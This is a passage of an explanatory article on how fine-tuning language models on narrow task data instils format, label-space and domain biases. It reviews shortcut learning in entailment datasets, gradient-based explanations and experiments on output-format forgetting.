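# Format, label-space and domain bias from task-specific training, and its effect on the generalisation of pre-trained models

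## Task-specific training and the claim that it narrows a model

Task-specific training is the further training of a general language model on labelled examples of one task, or of a fixed collection of tasks. It usually makes the model better at those tasks, but researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have long suspected that it can make the model worse elsewhere. The examples in a dataset resemble one another in ways unrelated to the task, and the model may learn these resemblances along with the task. Researchers have focused mainly on three kinds of resemblance: a fixed layout of questions or answers (format bias), a fixed set of permitted answers (label-space bias) and a single kind of text (domain bias).

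### How language models learn tasks

Developers first pre-train a model on a very large general corpus, without labelling the text. They adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting missing or upcoming words. The result is called a pre-trained model.

Fine-tuning continues to update a pre-trained model's weights, but on a much smaller dataset. It usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Training a model to reproduce answers supplied in the dataset is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

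In-context learning does not change the model's weights. The user puts an instruction, some solved examples or both into the prompt, and the model continues the text. Brown and colleagues call a prompt few-shot if it contains several examples (typically 10 to 100 in their tests), one-shot if it contains one, and zero-shot if it contains only the instruction.

Meta-training is fine-tuning meant to improve in-context learning. In the version that Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) called MetaICL, each training step picks one task from a large collection, draws k + 1 examples of it and joins them into one sequence. The model learns to produce the last answer given everything before it, which means maximising P(yₖ₊₁ | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, xₖ₊₁), where each x is an input and each y its answer. With k = 16, the model sees sixteen solved examples followed by one unsolved example in both training and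 testing.

Instruction tuning replaces the solved examples with a description of the task. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 existing datasets, fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter Google model on the mixture, and called the result FLAN. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), developers now tailor the instruction-response pairs to what users will want.

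### Format, label space and domain

Textual entailment, also called natural language inference, is the task of judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. In the example used here, the premise is "The museum closed its east wing in March for repairs" and the hypothesis is "Part of the museum was shut in March." The first row of the table uses a template from *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022), and each later row changes one property. The alternative wording follows a template in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), which introduced the T0 model. The clinical pair comes from *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018).

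| Property changed | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| None | The museum closed its east wing in March for repairs. question: Part of the museum was shut in March. Is it true or false? | True |
| Input format | If the museum closed its east wing in March for repairs, is it also true that part of the museum was shut in March? Reply True or False. | True |
| Output format | As in the first row | A wing is part of the museum, and it closed in March, so the answer is True. |
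| Label space | As in the first row, but ending "Is it true or false or neither?" | True, chosen from True, False and Neither |
| Domain | She was not able to speak, but appeared to comprehend well. question: Patient had aphasia. Is it true or false? | True |

The input format is the layout, template and fixed wording used to present a task to the model. The output format is the length, style and form of the answers. *Synthetic Data RL* (2025), which generates training data from task descriptions, uses an input instruction that fixes the opening sentence of every input and an output instruction that fixes the tags that must surround the reasoning and the answer.

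The label space is the set of answers allowed in a classification task, including the words used for them. Replacing "True" and "False" with "Yes" and "No" therefore changes the label space even though the judgement stays the same. A domain is the subject matter and kind of text the examples come from. It is the least precisely defined of the four terms. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed more than 400 papers and found no precise definition, only broad agreement that domains differ in topic or style.

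In practice the properties overlap. Adding "Neither" to the permitted answers also changed the question in the table, because the template names the options. Wei and colleagues went further and appended a list of the permitted answers to their classification prompts. Researchers also use the terms differently. Wang and colleagues count language, typical length, punctuation, capitalisation and the pair "True" and "False" as "format", so some of their findings about format are also findings about label space.

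### The claim and its premises

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) made the best-known version of this claim in *Pre-Training to Learn in Context*. They wrote that training directly on downstream tasks, the tasks people eventually want done, brings "undesired bias on specific input formats, label spaces, or domains" and that this hurts generalisation. The claim was aimed at meta-training of the kind used in MetaICL. It appears in their introduction, without a citation, to motivate their own method, which builds training examples from ordinary text. Their list omits output format, which Wang and colleagues had treated as central to the problem in 2022.

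Brown and colleagues had raised a similar concern in 2020. They argued that the more expressive a model is and the narrower its training data, the more it can rely on spurious correlations, which are regularities that hold in the data for no reason connected with the task. Benchmark scores may then exaggerate how well a fine-tuned model does the underlying task. They did not fine-tune GPT-3, so their paper does not test this. They were also concerned that a model would fail at its own task once the data changed, whereas Gu and colleagues were concerned with tasks the model had never trained on.

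Set out step by step, the claim of Gu and colleagues needs five premises:

1. Task-specific data are narrow. A dataset tends to have one layout, a handful of permitted answers and one kind of text.
2. Training picks the narrowness up along with the task.
3. The model applies what it picked up where it does not belong. One of the models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on entailment, for example, answered "True" to a request for a summary.
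4. Performance on new tasks falls as a result.
5. Broader data would avoid this.

Anyone can check whether a dataset is narrow by looking through it. Learning its narrow habits can be useful, as when a model learns to answer true-or-false questions with "True" or "False". Such a habit becomes a problem only when it spreads to other prompts, and the argument depends mostly on showing that it does. A lower score on a new task is not enough to show this, since the model might have lost the relevant knowledge instead. Success with broader data is not enough either, since such data may contain more that is worth learning and so would help even if narrow formats and labels did no damage.

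### Two meanings of harm

The claim that task-specific training "hurts generalisation" can mean that a fine-tuned model does worse on new tasks than it did before fine-tuning, or that it does worse than it would have after training on broader data. Someone deciding whether to fine-tune at all needs the comparison with the original model, while the comparison with broader data matters more for choosing between datasets.

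Task-specific training has clearly made some models worse on unseen tasks. In 2021, Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved their models of 68 and 137 billion parameters on such tasks, but made those of 8 billion and fewer worse. They suggested that the training tasks had used up the small models' capacity. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Min and colleagues improved a model of only 770 million parameters by meta-training it.

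Recent papers report much larger falls. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three models on short factual answers in two domains. Scores dropped by 35 points on average across four benchmarks that require a written response, including tests of instruction following, mathematics and coding. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test graded by the probability the model gave each option, dropped by only 0.4. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average loss of 33.2 points in general capabilities, alongside a rise in mathematical correctness from 40.6% to 65.0% on problems that also set rules for the form of the answer.

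Narrow data do not always have this effect. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 42,000 examples of a single classification task, with answers only one token long (a token is a word or part of a word). Its accuracy barely changed on two general benchmarks, going from 0.854 to 0.856 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and from 0.595 to 0.596 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), fine-tuning helped almost only in the domains it covered, but general language abilities survived. A model that gains nothing on a new task has failed to transfer its training, but it has not become worse at that task.

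The results from Gu and colleagues show only that task-specific training helped less than training on broader data. On a benchmark of 105 varied tasks, their copy of MetaICL, which had task-specific training, scored 35.3, slightly above the untouched model's 34.3, while their own method, trained on broad text, reached 37.6. *Benchmark Shadows* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison with the training settings held fixed. Data that resembled the benchmarks raised narrow scores, while data chosen for wider coverage led to better generalisation.

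Even the comparison with the untouched model depends on the prompting method. Min and colleagues tested classification in domains absent from meta-training, such as finance and medicine. With sixteen examples in the prompt, the untouched model scored 30.6. Meta-training on tasks other than classification lowered the score to 28.1, and meta-training on other classification tasks raised it to 32.3, but the untouched model scored 32.6 with no examples. They also tried a variant that estimates the probability of the input given each label, rather than of each label given the input. With this variant, meta-training on the non-classification tasks raised the score from 39.6 to 48.0 instead of lowering it.

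The models that researchers start from, before any task-specific training, have changed since those experiments. Many developers now add a phase called midtraining, which mixes general text with specialised material, often including instruction-formatted data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines it as any phase between pre-training and the final training on target data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) also lists question-and-answer data as a usual ingredient. Shi and colleagues started from models that had already been instruction-tuned. A drop measured in 2026 is therefore usually relative to a model that has already seen many task formats, and it may not be comparable with a drop measured on a purely pre-trained model in 2021.

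### What counts as new

Generalisation also has several meanings. In the least demanding test, researchers split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other, so layout, labels and domain all stay the same. Hupkes and colleagues note that this was the standard test for decades, and that models with near-human scores on it often failed when the test data differed in some systematic way. A random split cannot reveal format, label-space or domain bias, because the quirks a model relies on in the training data are also present in the test data.

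Other tests deliberately change one thing. A test of wording puts the museum question in a different template. The T0 paper reports the median and spread of scores over many such templates, so that the result does not depend on one favourable wording. A test of labels adds "Neither" or replaces "True" with "Yes". A test of domain replaces the museum with a hospital ward.

New tasks are the hardest to define. Some researchers call a task new if its particular dataset was absent from training. Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into twelve clusters and applied a stricter rule, counting a dataset as unseen only if training had included nothing from its cluster. When testing entailment, they also excluded paraphrase detection from training because the two tasks are so similar. The T0 paper acknowledges that the boundaries between tasks are fuzzy and says it leans towards grouping datasets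 by format rather than by the skill they require. This matters for Gu and colleagues' claim because, if tasks differ mainly in format, a new task nearly always has a new format too, and a low score does not show whether the task or the format caused it.

Most of these studies also don't report how the model scores on the test tasks without fine-tuning. Hupkes and colleagues point out that researchers who fine-tune on one set of tasks and test on another could easily include this score, but that few do.

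In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on one dataset at a time and compared each result with the original model. The fine-tuned models mostly did better on data similar to their training set. On the same task in a different domain, models trained to detect paraphrases or judge entailment still beat the original, while those trained to write summaries or questions did worse than it. On different tasks, models trained on classification generally failed when they had to write text. Yang and colleagues suggest that classification carries over to new domains more easily because its few permitted answers stay the same, whereas the text a model has to write changes with the domain.

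## How regularities in the training data become shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers on the training data but is not the intended task, so it fails when the data change. Two different kinds of regularity can produce one. A label cue is a feature that appears more often with one answer than with the others. In entailment data, for example, hypotheses containing "never" are often false, and a model can raise its score by looking for that word. A constant pattern is a part of the data that never varies. If every prompt ends with "Is it true or false?" and every answer is "True" or "False", a model can answer correctly while ignoring that question.

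Most research on shortcuts deals with label cues, but the three biases that Gu and colleagues named are mainly constant patterns. A label cue causes mistakes on the task the model was trained for whenever it suggests the wrong label, whereas a constant pattern can cause them only on other kinds of prompt.

### Overfitting and class imbalance

Learning either regularity is different from overfitting. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an overfitted model as one that gets worse on test data while its training error falls or levels off. Such a model has learned details of individual examples. A shortcut also works on held-out examples, so learning it raises the test score. More data from the same source helps reduce overfitting but leaves the shortcut in place.

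A steady test score does not rule out memorisation. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and compared the model after three and ten epochs, or passes through the data. Accuracy on the GSM8K test was 75.6% after three epochs and 76.4% after ten, but the ten-epoch model assigned far lower probability to the reference solutions and scored an average of 2.1 points lower on six other mathematics benchmarks.

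Class imbalance means that one answer is more common than the others. If 90% of the answers are "True", a model that always answers "True" scores 90%. Balancing the answers fixes this but may leave label cues in the data. In SNLI, a large entailment dataset, the three labels are equally common, so guessing scores 33.3%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small model scored 61.6% when trained on the hypotheses alone and 89.4% when trained on both premises and hypotheses. Balancing also leaves constant patterns in place, since a dataset with equal numbers of "True" and "False" still contains no other answers.

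### Label cues in entailment data

Some of the best-known evidence on label cues comes from SNLI and its successor MultiNLI (MNLI), which covers more genres. For both datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) showed that this procedure leaves clues to the label, known as annotation artifacts. A simple classifier trained on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, got 67.0% of SNLI right. On MultiNLI it got 53.9% right for genres seen in training and 52.3% for genres absent from it. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

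To find the clues, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label, log [p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label))], which is positive when the two occur together more often than chance would predict. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were associated with contradiction, and "animal" and "outdoors" with entailment, probably because workers had replaced specific words like "dog" and "beach" with general ones. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer and often added a purpose. The workers may have picked up some of these habits from their instructions, where the sample entailment mentioned "animals outdoors" and the sample neutral sentence described puppies running "to catch a stick". Individual words were limited clues, however. Of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in MultiNLI, even the most frequent occurred in only 7.6% of contradictions.

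A stronger model may not use the clues that a simple classifier finds, so Gururangan and colleagues retested three models that saw both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and 72.7% on the rest. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the artifacts. Some of the gap may have another cause, because an example with an obvious clue can also be easier to reason about, such as one where the hypothesis replaces "dog" with "animal".

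In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), three models trained on full MultiNLI pairs scored between 35.2% and 35.5% when tested without the premises, no better than always picking the most common label. This is weak evidence that the models did not rely on clues in the hypotheses. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, found that damaged input can push a model towards a single answer. After they removed all nouns, one model gave the same answer to at least 96% of the items in three datasets. A model that reacted this way to missing premises would score no better than always picking the most common label, even if it used clues in the hypotheses when given complete examples.

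McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, designed a more direct test called HANS, in which a model that relies on a particular shortcut has to fail. It targets three related rules, which treat a hypothesis as true if it is built from the premise's words, an unbroken stretch of the premise, or a complete grammatical unit within it. The word-overlap rule wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor". But it works well on MultiNLI, whose training set has 2,158 examples that support it and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle these by learning a second shortcut.

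HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. The rules give the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. After fine-tuning, BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS it scored 95% to 99% where the rules were right. Where they were wrong, it scored 16% for word overlap, 4% for unbroken stretches and 16% for grammatical units, against 50% for guessing. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, but they scored about the same on both halves (75% and 77%), so difficulty does not explain BERT's pattern. In a rerun for *UNMASK* (2026), BERT averaged 9.5% on the misleading word-overlap pairs, with a spread of 9.8 points.

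McCoy and colleagues attributed BERT's errors on HANS more to the training data than to the model. Other research had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, yet it got every sentence pair wrong when the only difference was that the subject and object were swapped. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MultiNLI, equal to about 8% of its size, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy hardly changed.

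The added examples did not always improve BERT's accuracy on sentence types they didn't include. In one run, they included passive premises that did not entail the hypothesis, but no passive premises that did. BERT's accuracy on passive premises that entailed the hypothesis fell from 100% to zero, probably because it had learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

### Label cues in current models

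Newer models do better on HANS, but fine-tuning on MultiNLI still leaves a large gap. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models from 2024 on a small part of MultiNLI. The table compares them with BERT, whose HANS scores are averages over the three rules.

| Model after fine-tuning | MultiNLI | HANS, rule gives right answer | HANS, rule gives wrong answer |
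|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% |

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, without fine-tuning them. They removed the nouns from each example and calculated the percentage of each model's above-chance accuracy that remained, as 100 × (damaged score − chance) / (intact score − chance). The seven models that answered without first reasoning kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI. The same models kept 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models and so left fewer clues.

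The models might have memorised MultiNLI, which is old and widely copied. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some hypotheses imitated MultiNLI's style and others avoided its best-known clues. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). Keeping only nouns and verbs removes words such as "not" and "never", and all seven models tested this way kept more of their accuracy on the items that avoided the clues.

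On the intact items without clues, however, the eight models scored 93% to 98%. They use label cues but can manage without them, whereas BERT could not on HANS. The comparison between the two styles is imperfect because the hypotheses without clues were also longer and most items had only one human annotator. It also doesn't show where the models learned the cues, because the training data of several are secret.

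Having a language model write the training data does not remove the problem. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) describes a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI that scored 88% on entailment data written by GPT-4, compared with 72% on SNLI. Multiple-choice tests also contain clues. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), models did better than chance when they saw only the answer options.

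### Why a model learns constant patterns first

When two rules agree on every training example, the examples don't determine which rule a model learns. Gao and colleagues showed this with 200 arithmetic examples in which the first number was always the answer minus 2 and the second was always the answer plus 2, so adding 2 to the first number or subtracting 2 from the second always gave the right answer. They then tested Llama 3.1 8B on pairs for which the rules give different answers. For 17 and 5, for example, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. The model followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%.

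A pattern that never varies in the training data is consistent with more than one rule. For example, if every prompt in a dataset asks for "True" or "False", a model gets identical results on that dataset whether it gives those answers only when asked or always gives them. More examples of the same kind cannot show which rule the model should learn.

A small calculation explains why models pick up constant patterns so quickly. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains that supervised fine-tuning pushes the scores towards the target. The push equals the target minus the model's prediction, multiplied by the learning rate.

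Suppose a model gives "True" and "False" a probability of 0.02 each, and everything else a combined 0.96, for every example it sees. Half of the correct answers are "True" and half are "False".

| | "True" | "False" | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push when the answer is "True" | +0.98 | −0.02 | −0.96 |
| Push when the answer is "False" | −0.02 | +0.98 | −0.96 |
| Average push | +0.48 | +0.48 | −0.96 |
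| Difference from average, "True" examples | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Difference from average, "False" examples | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |

When a model is trained on a task with two permitted answers, the average training update makes both answers more likely and everything else less likely, regardless of the input. The model learns which answer fits which input from how individual updates differ from this average. These differences have opposite signs for the two answers, so they cancel out unless the model can already tell the two groups of examples apart.

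This can be made precise for the last layer of the model, which multiplies a list of features of the input, h, by a matrix of weights, W. Let m be the average push and d the difference for "True" examples. Let a be the average of h over all examples, and let b be its average over "True" examples minus its average over "False" ones. The average change to W is then proportional to

m aᵀ + ½ d bᵀ.

The model learns the constant pattern from the first term and the task from the second. If b is a tenth as long as a, the first term is initially about 33 times as large as the second. Once the probabilities have moved to 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, m is close to zero, and the second term is almost one and a half times as large as the first. The model therefore learns which answers are permitted before it learns which one is correct. A model that starts near 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, perhaps because earlier training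 trained it to follow the question, has little of the constant pattern left to learn.

Simpler networks learn in the same order. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) proves that certain linear networks first learn to output the average of the training answers, whatever the input. It also reports this behaviour in image-recognition networks. For balanced true-or-false data, the average is half "True" and half "False". If 90% of the answers were "True", the network would first learn that proportion, so it would pick up class imbalance in the same way.

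The pattern need not spread to other prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives Ren and Sutherland's formula for how training on one input, x, changes the prediction for another, x′. For small steps, the change in log-probability is about −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y). Here η is the learning rate, G is the gradient on the scores for the training example, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. K measures how far the scores for the two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way. Training on museum questions will make a model answer "True" to a request for a summary only if K is large for the two prompts.

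### The shuffled-label test

Wang and colleagues tested the order of learning in mT5, a multilingual Google model with 13 billion parameters. They used RTE, an entailment dataset with 2,490 training examples, and a copy of it with the answers randomly shuffled. Shuffling destroys the link between input and answer but keeps the patterns that all the examples share. The gradient on the shuffled data, which they called the format gradient, should therefore reflect these shared patterns but not the task itself.

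They calculated both gradients on the same batches of inputs and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Before fine-tuning, the cosine was close to 1, so the first update would have been almost the same with meaningless answers. After 400 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, it was about 0.2, and most of the drop came after step 300. By step 300, the model was already answering "True" or "False" even to unrelated trivia questions.

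RTE suits this test because it lacks the clues found in SNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a hypothesis-only classifier on RTE, and its accuracy was 47.7%, slightly below chance. So a dataset can have a strong constant pattern without an obvious cue to the label.

The cosine at step 0 is easier to interpret than the one at step 400. Once a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, training on shuffled labels, which are correct only half the time, pulls that probability back towards 0.5. The "format gradient" then partly reverses what the model has learned about the task, which would lower the cosine even if the model still had some of the format to learn.

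Shuffling also keeps the template, the permitted answers and the subject matter, so the test cannot separate the three biases. It covers only one model and one dataset, with gradients from only the last decoder layer. The model, mT5, scored 1.32% on SNLI before training, far below the 33% expected from guessing, which suggests that it rarely gave a permitted answer. A model that already follows such instructions would have much less format to learn, and its first gradients might be quite different.

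## Output format bias

Output format bias is the tendency to answer in the training data's format even when a prompt calls for a different one. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) treats it as a kind of forgetting that often begins early in fine-tuning and may leave a model's deeper knowledge intact. The shuffled-label test suggested that mT5 learned the answer format before the task. The third premise of the case against task-specific training is that this tendency then spreads to prompts that call for a different format.

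### Training on "True" and "False"

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) tested this premise most directly in *Preserving In-Context Learning Ability in Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, another version of the paper that contains the shuffled-label test. They fine-tuned mT5 on RTE, where every answer is "True" or "False", then tested it on eight other tasks. Each test prompt included one solved example, which showed the expected kind of answer.

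After 300 steps of training on RTE, 90% of the model's answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its answers to prompts asking for a German translation were also "True" or "False". RTE is a small dataset, and at 64 examples per step the model had gone through it almost eight times by step 300.

The table gives the scores before fine-tuning and at the checkpoint that did best on RTE within 1,000 steps. RTE accuracy rose from 47.65% to 92.06%.

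| Test task | Expected answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB (entailment) | True, False or Neither | 46.43 | 73.21 |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | True or False | 49.69 | 50.00 |
| TriviaQA | A name or short phrase | 17.58 | 0.15 |
| WebQuestions | A name or short phrase | 9.70 | 0.05 |
| English to German | A German sentence | 3.97 | 0.00 |
| English to Romanian | A Romanian sentence | 1.82 | 0.00 |
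| XSum (news) | A one-sentence summary | 6.41 | 0.00 |
| WikiLingua (how-to guides) | A summary | 4.59 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 17.52 | 15.43 |

The scores are accuracy for CB and WiC, the percentage of exact matches for the two question sets, and overlap with a reference text for translation (BLEU) and summaries (ROUGE-2). The original mT5 was already poor at translation and summarisation, so its scores there could not fall much, which makes the fall on TriviaQA more informative.

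Almost none of this shows in the average, which fell by only 2.1 points because CB, also an entailment task, gained 26.8. Wang and colleagues scored CB on 56 items, so that gain amounts to 15 more correct answers. Without that gain, the average would have dropped to 12.1. On the six tasks that need a different kind of answer, the average fell from 7.3 to 0.03.

WiC uses the same two answers as RTE but tests a different skill, and the model stayed at chance on it. Sharing an output format therefore kept the WiC score from falling but did not improve it. Another run by Wang and colleagues supports this reading. They fine-tuned mT5 on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with the answers A, B, C and D. None of the eight test tasks used these answers, and all eight scores, including those on CB and WiC, fell to about zero.

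T5, a related model trained mainly on English, also collapsed, falling from 34.15 to 0.02 on TriviaQA after fine-tuning on RTE. Adding a solved RTE example to every training prompt did not help mT5, which then scored 0.03 on TriviaQA. The answers in these examples were also "True" or "False", so the training data still contained no other kind of answer.

### Training on French translations

The habit can also involve much longer answers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of mT5 to translate English into French, which raised its BLEU score on that task from 1.98 to 41.80. The model saw at most 64,000 of the dataset's 15.8 million sentence pairs in 1,000 steps, so repeated passes over a small dataset cannot explain what happened on the other tasks.

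The average score over the eight test tasks fell from 17.52 to 9.15 with one solved example in the prompt, and from 18.75 to 11.67 with four. With four examples, translation into German fell from 8.83 to 0.18, translation into Romanian from 3.92 to 0.42, and TriviaQA from 19.02 to 3.15. CB also fell, from 51.79 to 32.14, because French training did not help with "True" and "False".

Some of these near-zero scores understate what the model could do. Asked to translate an English sentence into German, it produced a good translation in French. Asked where Harley-Davidson has its headquarters, it copied the question, correctly answered "Milwaukee, Wisconsin", and then wrote more questions and answers. An exact-match test counts that output as wrong. In both cases the model had understood the input and could do much of the task.

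More recent work describes the same difficulty with scoring. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that a model further pre-trained on code may reply to a question about the US president and then append a program, often with answers embedded in it. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the maths-trained model solved a polynomial remainder problem but wrote a capital R where the prompt required lowercase.

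*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates how much of a measured loss comes from formatting errors by scoring only the responses that contain the requested answer line. This raised the score of one fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 74.6 to 92.2 in mathematics and from 25.2 to 36.5 in logic. The method probably overstates the effect of format, because the questions on which a model follows the instructions may also be easier.

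### Worked solutions in place of answer letters

In the RTE experiment, short answers displaced longer ones. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, found the reverse in newer models that were already instruction-tuned. They fine-tuned three of these models on 50,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, which usually put the final answer in a box. They then gave each model all 14,042 MMLU test questions and told it to return only A, B, C or D.

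To follow the change more closely than the written answers allow, they added up the probabilities that the model gave the four letters as its first token:

P(A…D) = p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D).

A model that consistently answers with a letter still has a value close to 1, even if it is uncertain which letter is right. In the table, "accuracy" counts a response as correct if the right letter appears anywhere in it.

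| Model | P(A…D) | Did not follow the requested form | Put an answer in a box | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.954 → 0.201 | 20.5% → 99.9% | 1.8% → 67.6% | 54.5% → 47.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.981 → 0.399 | 11.4% → 63.7% | 0.0% → 53.3% | 69.4% → 68.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.962 → 0.371 | 59.9% → 88.1% | 0.0% → 21.3% | 55.4% → 52.2% |

The models copied the longer style of answer as well as the box. The share of responses over 200 characters rose from 2–4% to 37–76%, so many multiple-choice questions now received something like a worked solution. Llama often failed to use the requested format even before the training, so its P(A…D) is a better measure of the change than its rate of format errors.

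A standard MMLU test would have missed nearly all of this. It usually takes the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer, so the result stays the same if all four lose probability in proportion. The three models lost between 0.7 and 1.6 points when scored this way. This scoring method may also explain why MMLU scores barely changed in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

P(A…D) can also keep falling once a model disobeys the instruction almost every time. Qwen2.5 already did so at the normal learning rate, yet doubling the rate lowered P(A…D) from 0.201 to 0.156, and using five times the normal rate lowered it to 0.118. But accuracy dropped to 35.7% at the highest rate, so stronger training seems to have damaged more than the form of the answers.

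### Collision and erosion

Ren and colleagues distinguish two ways new training can displace old behaviour. In a collision, a few training tokens strongly contradict what the model confidently predicts. In erosion, many tokens each cause small changes that add up because they point the same way.

Their measure of a collision uses the push described earlier, which is the target minus the model's prediction. They square its entries and add them up to get the token's energy:

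E = 1 − 2p(target) + Σ p(token)²,

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Energy can be anywhere from 0 to 2. If a model gives the target a probability of 0.01 and some other token 0.95, the energy is about 1.88. If it gives the target 0.01 but spreads the rest thinly over thousands of tokens, the energy is only about 0.98. A surprising target is therefore not enough for a very high energy, because the model must also have been confident of something else. Whenever the energy exceeds 1.8, the model has given one wrong token a probability above 0.8.

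The drift away from answer letters seems to build up gradually over many training examples. Each maths solution that opens with a phrase such as "To solve this" makes the model slightly more likely to open that way. On a multiple-choice question, this takes probability away from the letters A to D. No single example has much effect, so there may be no particularly harmful example to remove.

If that is right, skipping high-energy tokens in training should protect against collisions but do little for P(A…D). Ren and colleagues found this pattern when they trained on GSM8K, a smaller set of mathematics problems. The results with the 50,000 problems were less consistent with it. Skipping tokens with an energy above 1.5 raised the final P(A…D) of Qwen2.5 only from 0.201 to 0.240, but raised that of Llama from 0.371 to 0.506. Some of Llama's drift therefore seems to have come from high-energy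 tokens, so a loss of format may combine both kinds.

A stricter limit of 1.0 brought Llama's P(A…D) back up to 0.847, but training under that limit did not improve the model's mathematics. Its GSM8K score was 62.2, compared with 62.6 before training and 76.8 after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Changing the layout of the maths problems

If erosion depends on similar prompts pushing the model in the same direction, making the prompts less similar should reduce the erosion. Ren and colleagues tested this with two layouts, one using the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" and the other "Problem:" and "Result:".

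They started with pre-trained models, which had no strong preference for either layout, and trained them to answer MMLU questions with a letter in one of the two layouts. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, using either the same layout or the other one. The table shows how often the models still gave MMLU answers in the right form, in the layout they had first learned.

| MMLU layout | Model | Before maths training | After maths in the same layout | After maths in the other layout |
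|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question/Answer | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.00% | 97.35% | 100.00% |
| Question/Answer | Llama 3.2 3B | 99.98% | 44.77% | 99.53% |
| Question/Answer | Qwen3 4B | 100.00% | 68.64% | 99.99% |
| Problem/Result | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 99.99% | 85.98% | 99.01% |
| Problem/Result | Llama 3.2 3B | 99.99% | 82.35% | 99.34% |
| Problem/Result | Qwen3 4B | 100.00% | 88.35% | 96.08% |

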